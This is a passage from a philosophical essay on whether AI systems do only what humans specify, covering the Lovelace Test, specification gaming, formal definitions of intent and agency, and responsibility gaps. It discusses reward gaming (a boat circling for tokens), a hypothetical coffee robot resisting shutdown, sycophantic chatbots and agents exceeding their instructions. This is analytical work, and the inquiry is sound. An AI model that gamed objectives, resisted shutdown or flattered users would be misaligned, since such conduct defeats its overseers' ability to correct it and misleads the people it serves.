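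Samuel's claim is consistent with his own program having beaten him. He and Wiener largely agreed about what these programs did, but they used "put in" differently. Samuel thought a programmer had put in whatever follows from the rules, while Wiener excluded consequences the programmer can't work out until it is too late. Wiener never suggested that a machine might break its own rules, so Samuel's remark about magic doesn't count against Wiener's argument.

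Samuel's claim about intentions is harder to defend. Suppose a passenger tells a taxi driver to get to the airport as fast as possible, and the driver speeds past a school. The speeding derives from the passenger's instruction, but the passenger may not have intended it. Similarly, a machine's step can follow from the programmer's rules even if the programmer didn't intend it.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments he drafted on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He much preferred Wiener's claim from the early 1950s that machines are dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they have a will of their own. But the learning machines in Wiener's 1960 article don't need a will to be dangerous either. They cause trouble by pursuing the purposes people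 gave them, faster than anyone can check.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They were unhappy with the test that Turing had proposed in 1950, in which a machine succeeds if people who question it in writing can't tell it from a human. In practice, they said, this encourages programmers to build systems that trick the judges. They wanted a test that depends on what a system's own designer can account for. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the conditions. An artificial agent *a*, designed by a human *h*, passes if and only if:

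- *a* produces an output *o*;
- *a* produces *o* by a process it can repeat, so that *o* isn't a hardware fluke;
- *h*, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

Opaque networks seem to pass this test far too easily. If the cancer classifier with a hidden shortcut from the first section misses a tumour, it will give the same answer when someone enters the same scan again, and its developers can't explain why. It therefore passes, but a test of originality shouldn't count misreading a scan as a success.

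Riedl reports the opposite criticism, that nothing can pass, because anyone with the resources to build an agent could also explain its output, given enough time. The criticism also applies to learning systems, because the designer can work out what data the system would have needed to produce that output.

The two criticisms assume different standards of explanation. If replaying the arithmetic or saying what data the network learned from counts as an explanation, developers can explain every output and no network passes. But if an explanation must identify the pattern inside the network that led to a particular answer, developers usually don't have one, and almost any output passes. Beisbart's objection to the definition of opacity applies here too.

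Research can also change the result of the Lovelace Test without changing the machine. By the stricter standard, one of OpenAI's small models passed the day before researchers worked out how it matches quotation marks and failed the day after, with the same weights. So the test has the problem that Delacroix found in Turing's surprises. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci might accept this, since they say the test concerns a relation between a system, its output and its human architect. But they also named it after Lovelace because, as they read her, only computers that originate things should be credited with minds, and it is hard to see how a gap in the architect's knowledge could be evidence that the machine has a mind.

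In a Vice article's wording, the agent must come up with something "that it was not engineered to produce". This wording is better in that it concerns what the engineers did and doesn't treat a lack of explanation as an achievement. But "engineered to produce" is as unclear as "specify", so it would also need to be defined.

Riedl's own version of the test does not depend on what the designer knows. A human judge asks the system for a particular kind of work and sets conditions, for example a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects demands that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the judge keeps adding conditions until the system fails. When Riedl proposed this test in 2014, no story generator could handle complex conditions, but chatbots now write stories like that on request. However, doing well on this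 test shows that a system is good at meeting specifications, which is almost the opposite of doing something nobody specified.

### Four readings of "specify"

Part of the trouble in all these exchanges is that "it does only what humans specify" can mean at least four things:

- human choices determine everything the machine does;
- people knew how to order everything it does, in Lovelace's sense of knowing the steps and giving them to the machine;
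- people foresaw everything it does;
- people wanted everything it does.

The claim about determination comes closest to being true of trained systems, but it needs some qualifications. Training usually starts from random numbers, and chatbots generally pick their words partly at random. What an AI agent does next can depend on a web page that its developers have never seen. Still, people wrote the program that responds to the random numbers and the web page, and no magic is involved. Marks makes this point in *Machines with Minds?* when he says that programs' answers sometimes surprise him but always result from their programming.

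However, to determine an outcome is to specify it only in a very weak sense. If a hiker kicks a stone loose and starts a landslide, the kick and the shape of the slope together determine where every boulder lands, but nobody would say that the hiker specified those places.

Lovelace's reading holds for the training run but not for most of what a network learns. Developers know the steps for adjusting weights and give them to the computer, but they don't know a series of steps for recognising a tumour, which is largely why they train a network instead of writing an ordinary program. Anybody can order a chatbot to translate a letter, but only in the sense of requesting a result, which doesn't require knowing the steps that produce it.

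"Specify" could never safely be taken to mean "foresee", even for programs that people write line by line, as Lovelace's lunar numbers and Turing's program show. Developers can foresee what trained systems will do to varying degrees. For example, they can often predict how many mistakes a classifier will make on images like those it learned from, without knowing which images it will get wrong.

Developers want most of what a good model does, or they wouldn't release it. But it also produces some outputs they don't want, and even one of these is enough to refute the claim that a machine does only what people specify.

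The readings come apart in different ways in the cases discussed so far:

| Output | Human choices determined it | People knew how to order it | People foresaw it | People wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lunar number from Babbage's Engine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winning values in a checkers program | Yes, with the record of games | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Yes, with chance and the opponent's moves | No | No | Yes |
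| The cancer classifier's shortcut | Yes, with chance | No | No | No |

Ordinary programs can also do things that nobody foresaw or wanted, because programmers make typing errors. Another programmer can find a typing error by reading the code, but nobody can find the classifier's shortcut by reading its training code.

Many arguments about AI switch from one of these readings to another. People often say that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, which is true if they mean determination, and then conclude that the company must have known what its product would do. Samuel moved from determination to intention. Others start from the fact that nobody foresaw what a system did, and conclude that the system must have decided on it independently. The Lovelace Test involves a version of that mistake, because it counts an output that the designer can't explain as one that the machine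 originated. A company could use both arguments, saying before an accident that its product only follows instructions and afterwards that nobody could have told it to do what it did.

The claim that a machine does only what humans specify is most misleading when people use it as reassurance. Someone worried about what a system will do next needs to know that people foresee its behaviour, or at least want it, but a program can produce behaviour that nobody foresaw or wanted.

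### Specification gaming

A learning program can meet an objective as written in a way its author did not want, which AI researchers call specification gaming. Wiener described such cases before the term existed. If a bottle factory is programmed to maximise productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If a machine learns strategy from a war game whose rules for victory don't match what a country wants, it may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in stories like "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

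A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a developer wants a program to learn to race a boat in a video game. Reaching the finish takes 20 steps, pays 10 points and ends the run. Beside the starting line is a token that pays 1 point and reappears every 3 steps. A run lasts at most 60 steps, and a boat that turns off to collect the token can't get back onto the course. The two options are therefore worth:

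finishing: 10 points

circling: 60 ÷ 3 = 20 tokens, so 20 points

The program starts by moving at random. After each run, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that moves that led to more points become more likely. The boat will probably come across the token long before it first reaches the finish, but even if it tries both options many times, it will settle on circling, because 20 points is more than 10. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a real program that did much the same in a boat-racing game, circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

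The developer might not notice the problem in advance, because circling scores more points than finishing only in runs of more than 30 steps. If the developer first tries the program on runs of 24 steps to save time, circling scores 8 points and finishing scores 10. The program then learns to finish, and the developer sees no problem with the rewards until someone lengthens the runs.

Some people would say that the circling boat is just carrying out a bad instruction, since the developer asked for points and got them. Samuel could have pointed out that the circling results from numbers the developer typed in, and that anyone could have foreseen it by dividing 60 by 3. On this view the solution is to give better instructions, and Wiener himself said we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

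Others would say that people didn't specify the boat's behaviour. The developer specified how to score behaviour, and the search for a high score led to the circling. Nobody wrote instructions for the boat to circle, expected it to or wanted it to.

Both descriptions of the race are accurate, because the first is about determination and the second about the other three readings. But there are two reasons to doubt that obedience describes trained systems well in general.

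A trained program doesn't follow the score. Suppose the developer makes the token worthless but doesn't retrain the program. If the score isn't among the program's inputs, the boat will keep circling without earning points, because the program's weights haven't changed. Behaviour learned in training can therefore outlast the specification that produced it.

The other reason is that most objectives don't pick out a single best behaviour. In the race, circling scores 10 points more than finishing, so it makes some sense to say that the scoring system specified circling. But on the images collected by the cancer classifier's developers, the shortcut may have scored exactly as well as a sound medical rule. In that case, the objective didn't favour the shortcut, and the network learned it because of details of the data and the training procedure. It would be odd to call that obedience to a bad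 order, since the objective didn't specify which rule to use. Instructions in plain language leave even more unspecified, which matters for laboratory experiments on language models and for the 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions.

Better orders help once someone knows what is wrong, but they can be hard to get right. The obvious repair to the race is to raise the prize for finishing to 25 points, more than circling can earn, but this works only if a boat that turns off can't rejoin the course. If it can, the best plan is to circle for 39 steps, collect 13 tokens and then spend 20 steps finishing, which earns 38 points. A developer who checks only whether the boat crosses the line will think the repair has worked. Taking away half a point for every step would fix the problem, even with the original prize of 10. Going straight to the finish would then earn 0 points,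 circling first and then finishing −6.5, and circling to the end −10.

If the developer sees the boat circle and runs the program again without changing the rewards, the circling is still unwanted, but it is now foreseen.

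## What intent and autonomy would be in a machine

Whether the racing boat that circles for tokens is literally trying to collect them depends on what trying requires. Part of the confusion comes from two similar words, intentionality and intent. Intentionality is the property of being about something. The belief that the door is locked has it, and so does the sentence "the door is locked". Intent is narrower, since it means acting in order to bring something about, so the sentence has intentionality but no intent. Some of the best-known arguments about machines concern intentionality, although people often cite them to show that machines have no intent.

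### Real or borrowed purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if people can predict a thing's behaviour well by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it has them. He called this approach "the intentional stance". One of his main examples was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle work out the computer's next move from its circuits or program, but that would take far too long, so the opponent asks what a player who wanted to win would do.

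Dennett accepted that a thermostat has very minimal beliefs, which makes many people suspect that, on his view, beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's method but treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent. We believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and we can believe in a system's goals for the same kind of reason. List adds that explaining the system by its goals must be clearly better than the alternatives. This rules out the thermostat, which we can explain as a simple switch, and the chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that maps each board position to the next.

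List's verdict on the chess computer is doubtful, because nobody could write that rule out in full or use it to predict a strong program's moves, whereas a good player who assumes the program wants to win can dismiss most moves at once. List also acknowledges in a note that we may be able to state the rule only by referring to the program's objective, in which case the goal is still part of the explanation.

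John Searle thought that successfully predicting a machine's behaviour by treating it as having intentions doesn't show that it has any. In a 1980 article he imagined himself in a room, knowing no Chinese but following English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back sensible answers. They could predict the answers by treating the room as a Chinese speaker, but Searle wouldn't understand the questions or the answers. He concluded that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use them.

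Dennett replied with a story about someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years with nobody to ask. All its purposes come from its passenger. But human purposes also have a source, because natural selection shaped our ancestors in ways that spread their genes. If the robot has no purposes of its own because they came from elsewhere, then we have none either.

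This is a good reply to the claim that a machine's purposes can't be real because they came from someone else. It doesn't answer Searle's main argument, which is that brains produce understanding and following rules for symbols doesn't, however either came about. Sileno and Zurek (2023) accept both points in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, saying that evolution can build purposes into living things as design can build them into artefacts, but that exhibiting a mental state isn't the same as having one. No experiment on behaviour could settle the dispute with Searle, because the room in his thought experiment already behaves exactly as if it understood Chinese.

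Deborah Johnson applied a similar view to ethics in her 2006 article "Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents". She argued that an action starts with an agent's intention to act, which arises from beliefs and desires. Computers lack these mental states, so in her view they aren't moral agents. She still called them moral entities rather than neutral tools, because the intentionality of the designer, the artefact and the user contributes to what happens. Designers give computers a disposition to respond to inputs in certain ways, and users supply inputs for their own purposes.

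Johnson's account fits a program that someone wrote line by line better than it fits a trained network. If a chatbot flatters its users because of how they rated earlier answers, the flattery needn't reflect anything the designers intended, and the users may not want it either. She could rightly reply that this doesn't show the chatbot intends to flatter. But then her argument depends entirely on her claim that computers lack mental states, because the purposes people give computers don't account for everything that directs their behaviour.

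In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders rejected the requirement that an agent have mental states. They said that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer takes into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). If it can also cause moral good or harm, they count it as a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

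Samuel's checkers program shows how the level matters. An opponent who plays it for several weeks sees it respond, make its own moves and improve. Someone who also observes the code sees a fixed procedure adjusting some numbers. Floridi and Sanders would say that the program is adaptable at the first level and merely follows rules at the second, and that neither observer is mistaken.

Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf accepted this method in 2008 but argued that Floridi and Sanders had neglected the importance of the designer's level. They pictured an artificial agent as controlled by a table that specifies its action in each state. A user may be unable to tell whether the agent can modify its table, but a designer can tell, and will see that an agent with an unmodifiable table only looks up entries that someone else put there. They therefore denied that such an agent is a moral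 agent. Even if an agent could rewrite its whole table, they argued, its designer would still be responsible for what it does.

Strictly speaking, a released language model whose weights no longer change is an agent with an unmodifiable table. But nobody wrote the table's entries or could read them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table with one row for every possible 100-word text would need about 10^470 rows. The designer of a large network often learns more by talking to it, as a user would, although Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf assumed that the designer's view reveals more than the user's.

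### Definitions that don't mention consciousness

Some computer scientists have tried to define intent without deciding whether a machine has a mind. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) distinguishes intending an action from intending an outcome. An agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and expected no alternative to turn out better. People having an epileptic seizure don't intend it, because they couldn't have done otherwise. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have taken the action had that action not affected the outcome.

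Suppose an agent loses 1 point when it presses a button. Pressing opens a door, which is worth 5 points to the agent, and makes a noise, which is worth nothing. Pressing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points and not pressing is worth 0, so the agent presses. To find out which result it presses for, we guarantee one of them in advance, whether or not the agent presses, and see whether it still presses.

| What we guarantee | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | What the agent does |
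|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | Presses |
| The door will open anyway | 4 | 5 | Doesn't press |
| The noise will occur anyway | 4 | 0 | Presses |

If the door would open anyway, pressing wastes a point, so the agent stops. It had been pressing in order to open the door. Guaranteeing the noise changes nothing, so the noise was a side effect, even if the agent knew that the button would make it. (Criminal law sometimes also counts a side effect as intended if the person was virtually certain of it.)

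The result depends on how the mechanism works. If the lock responds to sound, then guaranteeing the noise also guarantees the door opens, so the agent will stop pressing the button. It therefore intended the noise as a means of opening the door. An observer who only saw the agent press the button couldn't tell the two mechanisms apart.

We need a more careful test when an agent has two good reasons to act. Suppose the button also turns on a light worth 5 points, so that pressing is worth 9. If we guarantee only the door or only the light, pressing is still worth 9 and not pressing only 5, so testing one outcome at a time would suggest that the agent intended neither. If we guarantee both, not pressing is worth 10 and the agent stops. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would remove the reason to act, and count everything in that set as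 something the agent intended to affect. The noise isn't in the set, because guaranteeing the door and the light is enough to remove the reason to press.

They acknowledge that the answer can depend on how the observer divides what happens into events. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. If we treat the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him. If we treat them as one event, the person intended his death. A developer could exploit this to clear a machine of a bad intention by drawing fine enough distinctions between events.

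*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent and corrects a mistake in it. Under that definition, an agent intends to bring about the best of the results that it thinks its action might have. For an app that recommends videos and scores points while they play, the best possible result may be that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the app can't influence. The definition implies that the app intends this and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that it does bring about. Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent believes its decision affects.

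Their definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that fetches coffee may need to buy beans and to stop people from switching it off before it has finished. It would skip the second step if nobody was going to switch it off, so when it resists, it does so in order to get the coffee. Nobody needs to have given it a desire to stay on. Samuel allowed for such subsidiary intentions, which he said a machine derives from the programmer's. His description leaves out the possibility that the programmer is the person trying to switch the robot off.

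Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that an observer can apply from behaviour alone, without seeing inside the system or knowing its goals. They prove that it agrees with the other version if the system always does what is best for it, whatever we change, and changes course only when that is strictly better. Real systems don't fully meet these conditions. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it translated them. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the added statement probably did more than guarantee that the user had this knowledge. Naming the explosive may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have given more weight to its training to avoid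 harm.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency rather than intent. An agent is roughly a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square to its left and another to its right. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is:

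0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the chances for left and right swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left is adapting to what its choices now achieve.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the device on in a cold room even if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reward. The boat keeps circling after the token becomes worthless, but if the developer retrained it, the training process would produce a boat that raced, so on this view the training process is an agent and the finished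 boat generally isn't.

This gives some support to the view that a machine's purposes really belong to its maker, but less when the machine is a language model. Even with frozen weights, a language model can suggest pulling a lever if it is told in the prompt that the lever now opens the door. Ward and colleagues rely on this kind of flexibility to argue that it is reasonable to apply their test to GPT-4.

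Searle could still say that the button agent only behaves as if it intended to open the door, and he might be right. But the test helps us predict what a system will do. If it stops pressing the button when the door is already open, we can expect it to look for another way through when someone disconnects the button, whether or not it understands what a door is.

### What opacity shows about intent

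A program can be opaque without having a will of its own, though people sometimes treat the fact that nobody understands a network as a sign that it has one. Turing's number program was opaque to anyone who saw only its answers, and supposing that it wanted something wouldn't have helped them understand it.

List comes close to inferring intent from opacity. After excluding the chess computer and the thermostat, he says that viewing a system as an agent may be warranted if it is so complex that other explanations are impractical. But the failure of other explanations isn't enough, because an explanation in terms of goals may fail too. It has to predict what the system will do when circumstances change. List can accept this, because his general criterion demands good explanatory reasons. He also denies that free will requires unpredictability, since he still chooses a non-alcoholic drink in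 a restaurant when his friends can predict that he will order one.

Opacity explains why people talk about what a chatbot "wants". Dennett's chess player adopts the intentional stance towards a computer, treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, because working through its circuits would take too long. A user who can't inspect a network has even less choice. This way of talking reflects the user's limited access to the machine, though it may also describe the machine correctly.

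The opposite argument is that a machine can't have intentions because the people who built it know they never put any in. If that means that nobody wrote an intention into the code, it is true of trained networks but proves very little, since nobody wrote their ability to translate Welsh into the code either. The training objective of predicting the next word doesn't settle the question either. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because their outputs only fit statistical patterns. List cites a 2025 article in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply that accurate beliefs might help a system predict words, just as they help people choose investments or get from Prague to Toronto. Training could then produce states that work like beliefs even though belief isn't part of the objective. They regard this as largely an empirical question.

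Others say that a computer only does arithmetic, so it can't have intentions. Dennett pointed out that each of us consists of about a hundred trillion cells, none of which has a mind. List similarly argues that a correct description of a system's small parts doesn't make it wrong to describe the whole in terms of goals. Someone who knew every event in a voter's brain could still truthfully say that she raised her arm because she meant to vote yes.

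Understanding a system completely wouldn't rule out intent under the formal definitions either. A programmer could write the button agent in a few lines that compare the value of pressing with the value of not pressing. Anyone could follow every step, and the agent would still press the button in order to open the door. And a system doesn't have intent in this sense just because it is opaque.

Opacity removes one kind of evidence. On List's account, an agent controls an action if it wouldn't have acted without some internal state, such as a goal, and would also have acted in similar circumstances with that state. Researchers who found such a state in a network could change it and see what happened. If they can't find one, they have to rely on behaviour, as people mostly do with each other.

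### Intentions or roles

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, the game of twenty questions, a person picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has picked one, but if the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. It seems never to have settled on one, so its claim to be thinking of an object was part of playing the character.

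This is a good reason to distrust what chatbots say about their own intentions, but it doesn't clearly show that they have none. An actor who plays a poisoner doesn't intend to kill anyone, because there is no poison in the cup, and he would stop if there were. But an AI agent that plays a ruthless assistant may have access to a real bank account. If it makes the same transfer a ruthless assistant would, and stops when the transfer is no longer needed, it passes the button test. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds themselves warned that a chatbot only playing at self-preservation could still do real harm.

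The idea of a role helps in deciding whether an intention belongs to the character or the model. If an aim appears when the prompt describes a ruthless assistant but disappears when it describes a cautious one, it is best ascribed to the character. An aim that persists across many prompts and characters is better ascribed to the model, and developers have more reason to worry about it because rewriting the prompt won't remove it. Some of the laboratory experiments on trained models provide evidence about which kind of aim these systems have.

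Recent writers disagree about whether current AI systems have intent or autonomy. According to List, Frank Martela argued in 2025 that AI agents built on language models already have "functional free will". List largely shares his approach but sets out criteria without claiming that current systems meet them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them.

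The 2026 overview considers Grindrod's argument, which draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model's words are genuinely about things because the model produces them by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview replies that this wouldn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, and so wouldn't justify crediting it with a mind. That seems right, and it again depends on the difference between intentionality and intention. But it counts against only one way of establishing machine intent, since an agent could pass the button test without producing any words.

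### Operating alone and choosing ends

Floridi and Sanders's condition for autonomy is easy to meet, since even an alarm clock changes its state without anybody touching it. Weak autonomy, which means operating without step-by-step direction, is a stricter condition, but AI agents meet it. Sven Nyholm objected in 2018 that such machines don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He argued that we should think of them as junior partners in a collaboration. List replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if it needs a prompt to become active, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. He also imagines a military drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance.

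The drone would have a lot of weak autonomy and perhaps no strong autonomy, because someone else decided that it should guard the coast. Sileno and Zurek make a similar distinction within moral reasoning. A machine may apply a standard, for example by working out which of two actions breaks a rule, while its designers decide what the standard is. Sileno and Zurek would say that a device reasons like a moral agent only if it both decides on the standard and applies it. By that test, the coffee robot that resists being switched off has found a new means, however unwelcome, to an end that someone gave it, rather than choosing an end of its own.

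Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that machines can't be free in the way that responsibility requires. A machine may choose its actions, but its designers determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices, so it is like a person who has been secretly manipulated. Courtenage allows that a machine designed loosely enough might escape this objection.

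Trained networks aren't necessarily machines of that kind, even though their developers don't set each belief or desire. Even if no human chose an end, the machine may not have chosen it either. If accidents in the training data leave a model with a habit of flattering people, the model is no freer than if a designer had put the habit there deliberately, because the lack of a manipulator doesn't give it control.

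A machine shouldn't have to choose its ends from nothing to count as autonomous, since people can't do that either. List notes that if free will required control over everything that shaped our characters, nobody would have it. People can, however, examine an aim they grew up with, decide it is flawed and give it up for reasons they accept. That is a more reasonable standard, and a machine that met it would have a fair claim to strong autonomy. This would be hard to verify, because a model that says it has reconsidered its goals may only be imitating what many people have written about reconsidering theirs.

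## The argument that creators remain responsible

Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who wants people to treat robots as tools they own, thinks that the makers of AI systems stay responsible for them even if the systems learn. Her argument in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2020) comes down to seven steps, some about facts and some about what ought to happen:

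1. People produce AI systems intentionally and for a purpose (factual).
2. Machine learning automates part of the design, but people still choose the algorithm, the data, the tests and the moment of release (factual).
3. People are by default responsible for whatever they make through a human process (normative).
4. No finding in biology or computer science fixes a point at which human responsibility must end (factual).
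5. Law works mainly by dissuading people from doing wrong, and penalties can't dissuade an AI system (factual, though people disagree about what law is mainly for).
6. If courts punished the system, the people behind it could use it to escape punishment (a factual prediction).
7. The law should therefore hold those people to account, and not the system (normative).

Most of the argument depends on the third step. Bryson presents it almost as a matter of definition, since "artificial" means made through a human process, but a definition can only establish who made a thing, not who is responsible for its use. If a stranger stabs someone with a kitchen knife, we blame the stranger, not the cutler who made it. The words "by default" allow for this by making the maker's responsibility a presumption, which holds until someone gives a good reason to set it aside. The stranger's decision to stab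 someone is a good reason.

Bryson's case for the presumption is practical. She says that responsibility isn't a fact of nature, and that societies design their laws, as they design their machines, to keep order and help people flourish. Makers who expect to answer for a system have a reason to test it and keep records. An investigator can check those records without understanding the inside of a network, just as an auditor can check whether a company's staff followed the right procedures without knowing how their synapses work. The investigator can ask the developer which data it used, what tests it ran and why it thought the results were good enough.

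To support the fifth step, Bryson imagines a robot carrying a camera, a timer and a bomb that will destroy the robot if the camera sees nobody for ten minutes. A person in that position would be desperate for company, but the robot may carry on as before. She accepts that a robot that could reason about the bomb might plan differently. The agent from the previous section, which presses a button to open a door, would stop if a court fined it more points than opening the door is worth. But the fine works only because someone made the agent count points. On her blog, Bryson makes the stronger claim that people can easily design artefacts to ignore any penalty. If so, a court that punished machines would depend on the goodwill of the makers it had excused. She compares a machine that takes the blame to a shell company, which people set up so that it can fail without any loss to them.

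This rules out punishing the machine, but it doesn't show that any human deserves punishment instead. That would follow only if someone were responsible for every harm, and often nobody is, as when lightning burns down a barn. So Bryson needs the presumption in her third step, and anyone who rejects her conclusion needs a reason to set that presumption aside.

### Control and knowledge

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked as a programmer, had already offered such a reason in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can't justly blame the maker of a learning machine for what it does, because the maker lacks the control and knowledge that blame requires. Coeckelbergh explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) that both conditions go back to Aristotle.

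People have control when they can choose among real alternatives and their choice affects what happens. A driver whose brakes someone has secretly cut can't choose to stop. Under the knowledge condition, a nurse is excused for injecting the wrong drug if she did so because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. But ignorance isn't always an excuse. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), gives the example of a driver who goes through a red light without knowing the rule and is still responsible, because drivers have a duty to know it.

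Matthias thought that responsibility for ordinary machines is easy to assign, because the operating manual states what the machine will do and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

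Learning machines don't fit this arrangement. Matthias describes lifts in a tall office building that keep adjusting to the flow of people. One leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and nobody in the building chose it either. The lift learns by trial and error, so it was bound to make some mistakes. In another of his examples, a robot dog learns to gallop, which saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Matthias calls this problem a responsibility gap. No human meets the usual conditions for blame, and people can't blame the machine either.

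His lifts go on learning after installation, whereas many language models keep the same weights after release. Test results from before release therefore still apply to the same network, which puts the developers in a better position than the lift manufacturer. But the developers can't test every request users will make, and they mostly can't explain why the model passed the tests it did.

Bryson's comparison with auditing partly answers the point about knowledge, since employers are responsible for much of what their employees do even though they don't understand their employees' brains. However, employees are also responsible for their own actions, so there may be someone to blame even when the employer did nothing wrong. There may be no one to blame when an AI system causes harm and its creators did nothing wrong.

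### The decision to release

A driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that she is responsible, even though she had no control of the car during the crash, because she knew the risk when she chose to drive. It argues that people who use self-driving cars are responsible for the same reason, since everyone knows that such a car could hit a cyclist, even if nobody can tell when or where.

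The chapter concedes that there may still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. But makers can sometimes foresee that something will go wrong even when they can't say what. Suppose that a company's customers run its AI agent 1,000 times, and that each run has a 0.1% chance of some harm that nobody can describe in advance. If the runs are independent:

chance that one run causes no harm: 0.999

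chance that no run causes harm: 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

chance of at least one harm: 1 − 0.37 ≈ 0.63

The company can't foresee the specific harmful event, but it can foresee that one is likely. With 5,000 runs instead of 1,000, the chance of at least one rises to over 99%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. A single hidden flaw might affect every run, and then the chance of any harm could stay at 0.1%, but all 1,000 runs would go wrong together.

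The company can estimate the rate from how often the agent caused unexpected harm in its own tests. Even if no test caused harm, the rate may still be high enough to matter. An agent with a 0.1% rate has a 37% chance of causing no harm in 1,000 test runs, and one with a 0.3% rate has about a 5% chance. If customers then use the agent a million times, a 0.1% rate means about 1,000 harms.

Matthias rejects statistical foresight in a footnote. He says that if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help to answer the question of responsibility. He is right that such a figure doesn't give anyone control over a particular lift. But people can be responsible for imposing a risk without knowing who will suffer from it. Someone who throws bricks off a motorway bridge at night is responsible for the risk, even though they can't know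 which car they will hit, or whether they will hit one.

People can foresee that harm is likely without being to blame for it. Vaccine makers know that a few people will have serious reactions, and we don't blame them if the benefits are much greater and they have warned people. To compare an AI agent's benefits with its harms, the company needs some idea of how bad the harm could be, and it can't get one from the 0.1% figure. It can often limit the harm instead. For example, an agent that can only read a calendar can do much less damage than one that can also send money.

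A company that takes less care than it should is negligent. Suppose a company expects one harm in every 1,000 runs, at an average cost of £20,000. Having a person approve payments during those runs would cost £4,000 and halve the number of harms, so it would prevent £10,000 of harm on average. The company would struggle to excuse leaving this precaution out, even though nobody could have described the accident beforehand. Bryson suggests that the law could also treat it as negligence not to take proper steps towards accountability, such as keeping records.

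Makers who took every reasonable precaution aren't negligent. Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, imagines a care home where robots help residents to stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower makes noise outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

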